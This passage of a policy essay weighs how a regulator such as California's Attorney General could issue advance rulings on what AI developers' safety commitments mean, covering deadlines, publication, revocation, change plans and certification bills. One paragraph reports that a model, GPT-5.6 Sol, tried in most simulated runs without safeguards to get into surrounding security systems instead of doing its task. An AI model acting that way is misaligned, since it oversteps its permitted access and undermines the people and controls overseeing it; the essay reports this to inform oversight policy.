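The official who can sue is the strongest candidate to issue the ruling, because that official can promise not to sue. In California this is the Attorney General, whose lawyers are experienced in interpreting documents but less experienced with AI. A specialist agency would understand the test results better, but its ruling might not bind the Attorney General. The Attorney General could therefore issue the ruling and consult technical experts when needed, at the developer's expense.

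A private auditor would be a poor choice for this job. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal regulation, lets private verifiers check whether a developer follows its framework but gives them no direct role in interpreting the federal standards. ARI treats this check as a technical comparison of conduct with a published text. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute suggests that the check can also require interpretation, since an auditor would have had to choose a reading of the text before making the comparison.

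A developer might also try to reserve the right to decide what its commitment means. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. This is sensible for running a company, but a regulator should not defer to a similar provision about the meaning of a promise, because the developer could then settle any legal dispute in its own favour after the dispute had begun.

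A ruling should also bind other public officials who could sue over the same breach, such as district attorneys using the Unfair Competition Law. Otherwise, the developer would still face an injunction, which would probably cost it far more than SB 53's penalty. The case for blocking claims by people the model injures is much weaker, because they had no part in the ruling and the developer supplied most of the facts.

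It is less obvious whether an unfavourable ruling should bind the developer. If it did, fewer developers would ask for one. A non-binding ruling seems better because a developer should be able to get a court's view of a doubtful clause. If the developer ignored the ruling and lost in court, a judge might well consider that when setting the penalty.

### Deadlines and expiry

Thirty days should be enough to rule on a question about wording, not counting the time the developer takes to supply missing facts. The developer would need to apply before it let most employees use the model, not shortly before the public launch.

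It is harder to decide what should happen if the regulator misses the deadline. If silence counted as approval, an overworked office could approve a dangerous plan without reading it. Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology identifies a similar weakness in OpenAI's proposal for mandatory federal testing, which would let a developer release its model if the government's testers ran out of time. Khan concludes that the requirement would be only as strong as the agency's capacity to test.

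If silence counted as a refusal, the regulator could stop a release by doing nothing, and the ruling would become a licence. ARI's proposal would go part of the way towards this by halting development or deployment while anyone disputes whether a safeguard is adequate. A halt may be right when the danger is serious, but it makes a quick answer much more important.

The best default is probably for an unanswered request to change nothing. The developer could wait or go ahead at its own risk, as it can today. It should also be able to show a court that it asked in time, which would be some evidence of good faith.

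The two parts of a ruling need to expire at different times. The interpretation of the commitment's wording can last until the developer changes the clause or the legislature changes the law. The part that depends on what the model can do should expire much sooner, perhaps after six months. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI already promises to consider every six months whether to update the safety reports for its most capable models.

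### Publication and new evidence

The regulator could publish the clause, both readings, the answer and the reasons without revealing anything dangerous. The developer would use a confidential annex for details such as unpatched vulnerabilities or ways past a safeguard. Somebody other than the developer should decide what belongs in the annex. Khan notes that under OpenAI's proposal a developer would choose its own redactions, for reasons broad enough to cover almost anything. Khan recommends filing the full version confidentially with a regulator and naming an official to settle disputes about what the public version leaves out.

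The regulator could also publish the question before answering it and give outsiders ten days to comment. This would partly address the objection that frequent requesters shape the rules when nobody argues against them. The Midas Project, for example, could have pointed out the framework's separate row on long-range autonomy. But competitors may learn from a published question that a more capable model is coming, so the regulator might leave out the model's name and planned date.

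New evidence can appear soon after release. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol widely on 9 July 2026 and, on 1 September, published results from a test it had designed after the Hugging Face attack. In 56 per cent of simulated runs without its usual safeguards, the model tried to get into surrounding security systems instead of completing its assigned task. A developer whose ruling relied on earlier tests of such behaviour would have needed to tell the regulator about these results.

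A ruling should therefore list the events that the developer must report. For GPT-5.3-Codex, these could include the model solving one of Irregular's multi-stage scenarios or working unaided for longer than a stated time. ARI proposes giving developers four business days to report major changes in how far they have automated their research, and a similar limit would work here.

Developers also make honest mistakes. OpenAI corrected some health-related test results in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) 19 days after publishing it, because it had set up the tests wrongly, according to the card's change log. If a similar error voided a ruling retroactively, developers would have a reason not to recheck their work. The rule for HHS opinions is better because it spares a requester that could not have known of the problem. ARI would likewise protect a developer that corrects errors in its research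 filings in good faith.

### Revocation after release

If the developer told the truth and the regulator later changes its mind, revoking the ruling should affect only future conduct, and the developer should have time to comply. Such a revocation is fairly easy to carry out for a commitment about internal use, since OpenAI could suspend its employees' access to a model within hours. It could also restrict or withdraw a model that customers use through its servers, though it might need to give businesses time to move their work elsewhere.

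Revocation is much less useful once a developer has released a model's weights. The regulator could stop the developer from distributing more copies, but anyone who had already downloaded the weights could keep using and modifying the model. A developer that had told the truth would still be safe from penalties for the release, so the public would bear the consequences of the regulator's mistake.

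A reasonable rule would be to answer questions about wording for all developers, but demand stronger evidence whenever an answer relies on what an open-weight model cannot do. The developer would have to show that the model still lacked the capability after someone had tried to add it through training. In its framework, OpenAI suggests this kind of testing for models whose weights it plans to release. Refusing all rulings on open-weight models would go too far, because the meaning of a clause does not depend on how the developer distributes the model, and a refusal would put open developers at a disadvantage.

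The regulator could also ask the developer to offer the model through its own servers for a few months first. Evidence like the GPT-5.6 Sol result could then appear while the developer was still able to withdraw the model. The delay would hurt a company that competes by giving its models away, so it makes most sense for capabilities that could do severe harm.

### When the model changes

A developer may improve a model several times while a ruling is in force, so the ruling would have to say which updates need the regulator's approval. A developer that needed approval for every update would probably give up the ruling, as Upstart gave up its no-action letter. But if updates never needed approval, the ruling would soon protect a model the regulator had never considered.

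The difficulty arises only when the answer depends on a representation, such as a claim that the model lacks long-range autonomy. That representation can become false without any change to the model. In Irregular's tests of GPT-5.3-Codex, the testers used a command that made the model resume whenever it gave up. A simple addition like this can keep a model that tends to stop early working for much longer. A ruling therefore has to describe the tools and software around the model as well as the model itself.

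#### Change plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has faced a similar problem with AI in medical devices. A company that sells software for spotting strokes on brain scans may want to retrain it as more scans become available. Normally, a significant change to a device requires a new submission to the FDA. In December 2022 Congress created an alternative in section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The company can submit a *predetermined change control plan* with the device, and if the FDA approves both, the company can make the changes in the plan without another submission.

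FDA guidance from December 2024 asks the company to describe each planned change, explain how it will develop and test the change, and assess the change's benefits and risks. For example, the company that makes the stroke software might plan to retrain it for a new brand of scanner. The company would state which scans it would use, how accurate the new version had to be, and how it would tell hospitals about the update. If the new version missed the accuracy target, the company could not release it under the plan. The changes must also generally keep the device within its intended use, so the company could not use the plan to turn its stroke detector into a cancer detector.

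The law also guards against gradual drift. Many device makers reach the market by showing that their product is substantially equivalent to an existing device. A competitor that wants to use the stroke software as that existing device must compare its product with the version the FDA reviewed, not a version the company later changed under its plan. An AI ruling would need a similar fixed reference point. Ten small updates might each look harmless but together produce a much more capable model, so the developer should compare each new version with the one in its original request.

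A change plan attached to a ruling on GPT-5.3-Codex might look like this:

| Change | What OpenAI would have to do |
|---|---|
| Fix bugs or train the model to refuse more harmful requests | Repeat the agreed tests and keep the results |
| Make the model faster or cheaper | The same, and notify the regulator if any score rises by more than an agreed amount |
| Let the model work unattended for longer, or give it new tools | Submit new evidence before relying on the ruling |
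| Replace it with a new generation of model | Make a new request about the facts, but keep the answer about the clause |
| Release the weights | Make a new request, with tests of modified versions |

OpenAI already reapplies its Preparedness Framework when it makes a significant change to how people can use a model, such as releasing its weights, or when an update brings an unexpectedly large gain in capability. A regulator could start from those categories but would want numbers in place of words like "significant".

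Change plans would work less well for frontier models than for medical software. A stroke detector does one job, and its maker can measure whether it still does it. A developer that trains a general-purpose model to write better code may unintentionally make it better at hacking too. There was also no robust test for the capability that mattered most in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. The plan would have to rely on rough substitutes, with limits low enough to catch a dangerous change early, so some harmless updates would also trigger a review.

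#### Approving a test once

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, has a procedure that could help with the missing test. A company can submit a *topical report* on a safety question that affects many power plants. For example, a fuel supplier might describe a computer program that predicts how hot its fuel will get if a reactor loses cooling water. The commission's staff review the method and, if they accept it, publish their evaluation, including any limits on the method's use.

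A power plant's operator can then cite the approved report in its application. The operator must show that the method suits its reactor and that the conditions are met, but the staff do not review the method again. The supplier normally files a full version of the report and a public version without its trade secrets. If the commission's requirements later change enough to undermine the approval, the supplier and the operators that rely on the report must revise their documents or justify continuing to use the method.

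For AI, a developer or testing company could submit a method for measuring long-range autonomy. The regulator would approve it for certain uses, perhaps for coding models that work in a particular software environment. A developer could then cite the method in its request, report its model's score and show that the approval covered the model. The regulator would still rely on the developer to run the test honestly, but would not have to judge a new test for every release. Smaller developers would also benefit because they could use a test that someone else had paid to develop.

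The main problem is that AI tests quickly become useless. A nuclear review can take a year or more, which is acceptable because the physics of cooling water does not change. By contrast, OpenAI reported that its Astra model scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI then built a new version from more recent flaws because it was concerned that earlier material had contaminated the results. An approved AI testing method would need an early expiry date and a rule for retiring it once leading models approached the maximum score.

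### Certification instead of a ruling

Several states have considered a different kind of assurance, in which a private organisation certifies an AI product and the developer may get some legal protection in return. The best-known proposal is California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025), an April analysis of the bill, describes a version that gave "civil immunity for harms caused by an AI model or application" certified by a private body that the Attorney General would have chosen. The law firm Pillsbury called this a "certification shield" and described it as an affirmative defence, which the developer would have to raise and prove in court. Under a later version, a new state commission would have chosen the certifiers, according to the California Legislature's *SB 813*.

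The bill stalled in 2025. Andrew Freedman, a co-founder of Fathom, the group behind the idea, said that a new version would change the type of legal protection companies received (Axios, *Bill spotlight*, 2025). The Assembly passed the bill by 67 votes to 6 on 30 August 2026 (LegiScan, *CA SB813*), and Governor Newsom approved it on 9 September (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). MLex's *California legislature approves bill to assess AI safety risks* (2026) describes it as a framework for independent assessments of AI's potential safety risks. That summary doesn't mention immunity, so a developer can't safely assume that the 2025 shield survived.

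Other states have taken up the idea:

| State | Proposal | Status and legal protection |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | Study whether to create a system of independent verifiers | Signed in April 2026, with a report due by 1 November; no protection from the study itself |
| Connecticut | Voluntary pilot in which verifiers check products against state standards | Passed by the legislature |
| Ohio | Licences for verifiers | Bill introduced; a draft would create a presumption in the developer's favour, which an opponent could rebut |
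| Minnesota | Licences for verifiers | Bill introduced |

The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* calls for the study to consider the cost of such a system and whether a state agency could run it. Fathom (2026) reported that Virginia's bill passed 84 to 14 in one chamber and unanimously in the other, and also described Connecticut's pilot. Fathom promotes these laws, so it may overstate their momentum. In Ohio, a witness told legislators that schools and health-care companies might be early users because they could prefer suppliers with a verification mark, Citizen Portal reports. That would give developers a commercial reason to seek certification even without legal protection. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628* and a similar bill in the Minnesota Legislature contain the licensing schemes.

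The most serious objection to a certification shield is that it takes rights from injured people based on the decision of a company the developer pays. Certifiers that compete for customers may also become lenient. ARI wants to reduce this risk by sending fees through a fund run by the regulator, limiting how much of a certifier's revenue can come from one developer, and rotating certifiers. Even with these safeguards, ARI would give developers no legal shield. Ohio's rebuttable presumption is milder than immunity, but it still makes an injured person's case harder to prove.

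Supporters can reply that developers need a reason to volunteer for scrutiny, and that independent testing may prevent injuries that a lawsuit could only compensate. These are fair reasons to reward certification, perhaps with lower regulatory penalties, but doing so does not require taking away an injured person's claim.

A certifier assesses whether a product is safe enough, whereas OpenAI needed a ruling on what it had promised. A certifier could test GPT-5.3-Codex for long-range autonomy, and the Attorney General could decide whether autonomy mattered under the clause. ARI's blueprint and the FRONTIER Act, with its licensed verifiers, both provide for outside checks, but neither gives developers a procedure resembling a no-action letter.

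Utah has something closer to a no-action letter. Since 2024, a state office has been able to sign agreements with companies testing AI products. An agreement can reduce the fine for a violation or give the company time to fix the violation before it faces a fine. In September 2025, Senator Ted Cruz proposed a federal programme that would let AI companies apply for temporary waivers of existing rules. Both approaches relax government rules, but neither would help a developer find out what its own safety framework requires.

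### Why not just amend the clause?

The best argument against advance rulings on safety commitments is that developers, unlike taxpayers, can rewrite the text they are asking about. OpenAI could have added "if the model also has long-range autonomy" to its clause in an afternoon, instead of having a lawyer write a brief and waiting a month for a regulator to rule.

OpenAI has in effect gone further than this. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI (2026) published on 28 May, has no equivalent of the disputed clause, so a ruling on that clause would now matter much less under California law. OpenAI has also started to write as if its reading were settled. In the Astra system card, it says its Preparedness Framework requires safeguards for internal use because of the model's "cyber capabilities and ability to act autonomously".

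If nobody has used a model yet, amending the commitment is usually better than seeking a ruling on it. A regulator could reasonably decline to rule when the developer could remove the doubt by writing one clear sentence into the commitment.

A ruling on a commitment's original wording could settle whether a developer kept it for a model already released or in wide internal use, which amending the commitment cannot do. OpenAI employees were already using GPT-5.3-Codex when the company published its explanation of the clause, and a ruling would have established whether that use could continue without the safeguards. But a developer would be reluctant to ask about past conduct unless it expected a favourable answer, because an unfavourable one would be close to a finding that it had broken the law. A regulator could encourage such requests by promising a lower penalty to a developer that asks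 promptly and then complies.

A ruling would also help when an amendment might weaken a promise. If OpenAI's reading of the clause was right, adding a condition about autonomy clarifies it, but if the Midas Project's was right, the addition removes a safeguard from every model that is dangerous at hacking and has no proven autonomy. The developer has an obvious interest in calling the change a clarification, and SB 53 requires it to publish a justification only if the change is material. A regulator that first decided what the old clause meant could tell the public whether the amendment clarified or weakened it.

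This matters more because SB 53 lets a developer publish its justification up to 30 days after a change. A developer could weaken a promise, release a model the same day and explain itself weeks later. A legislature could close this gap without rulings by requiring developers to give notice before a weaker promise takes effect. ARI proposes a stronger solution, a federal minimum that never falls, because it thinks developers can now revise their commitments "at will". Either reform would reduce the need for rulings, though officials would still have to decide whether a particular change weakened the promise.

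Amending a commitment can also take longer than it seems. Six months after promising a clearer clause, OpenAI was still rewriting the Preparedness Framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. At the end of September, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was working on a framework for the safety evidence it wants before major training runs continue. OpenAI seems to have folded a one-sentence correction into a much larger revision. That was its choice, but companies often make the same one because changing a single sentence in a safety policy draws attention to it.

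A ruling programme could therefore be quite small. The regulator would accept questions about models already in use and about proposed amendments that might lower a safeguard. It would tell most other developers to write a clearer clause instead.
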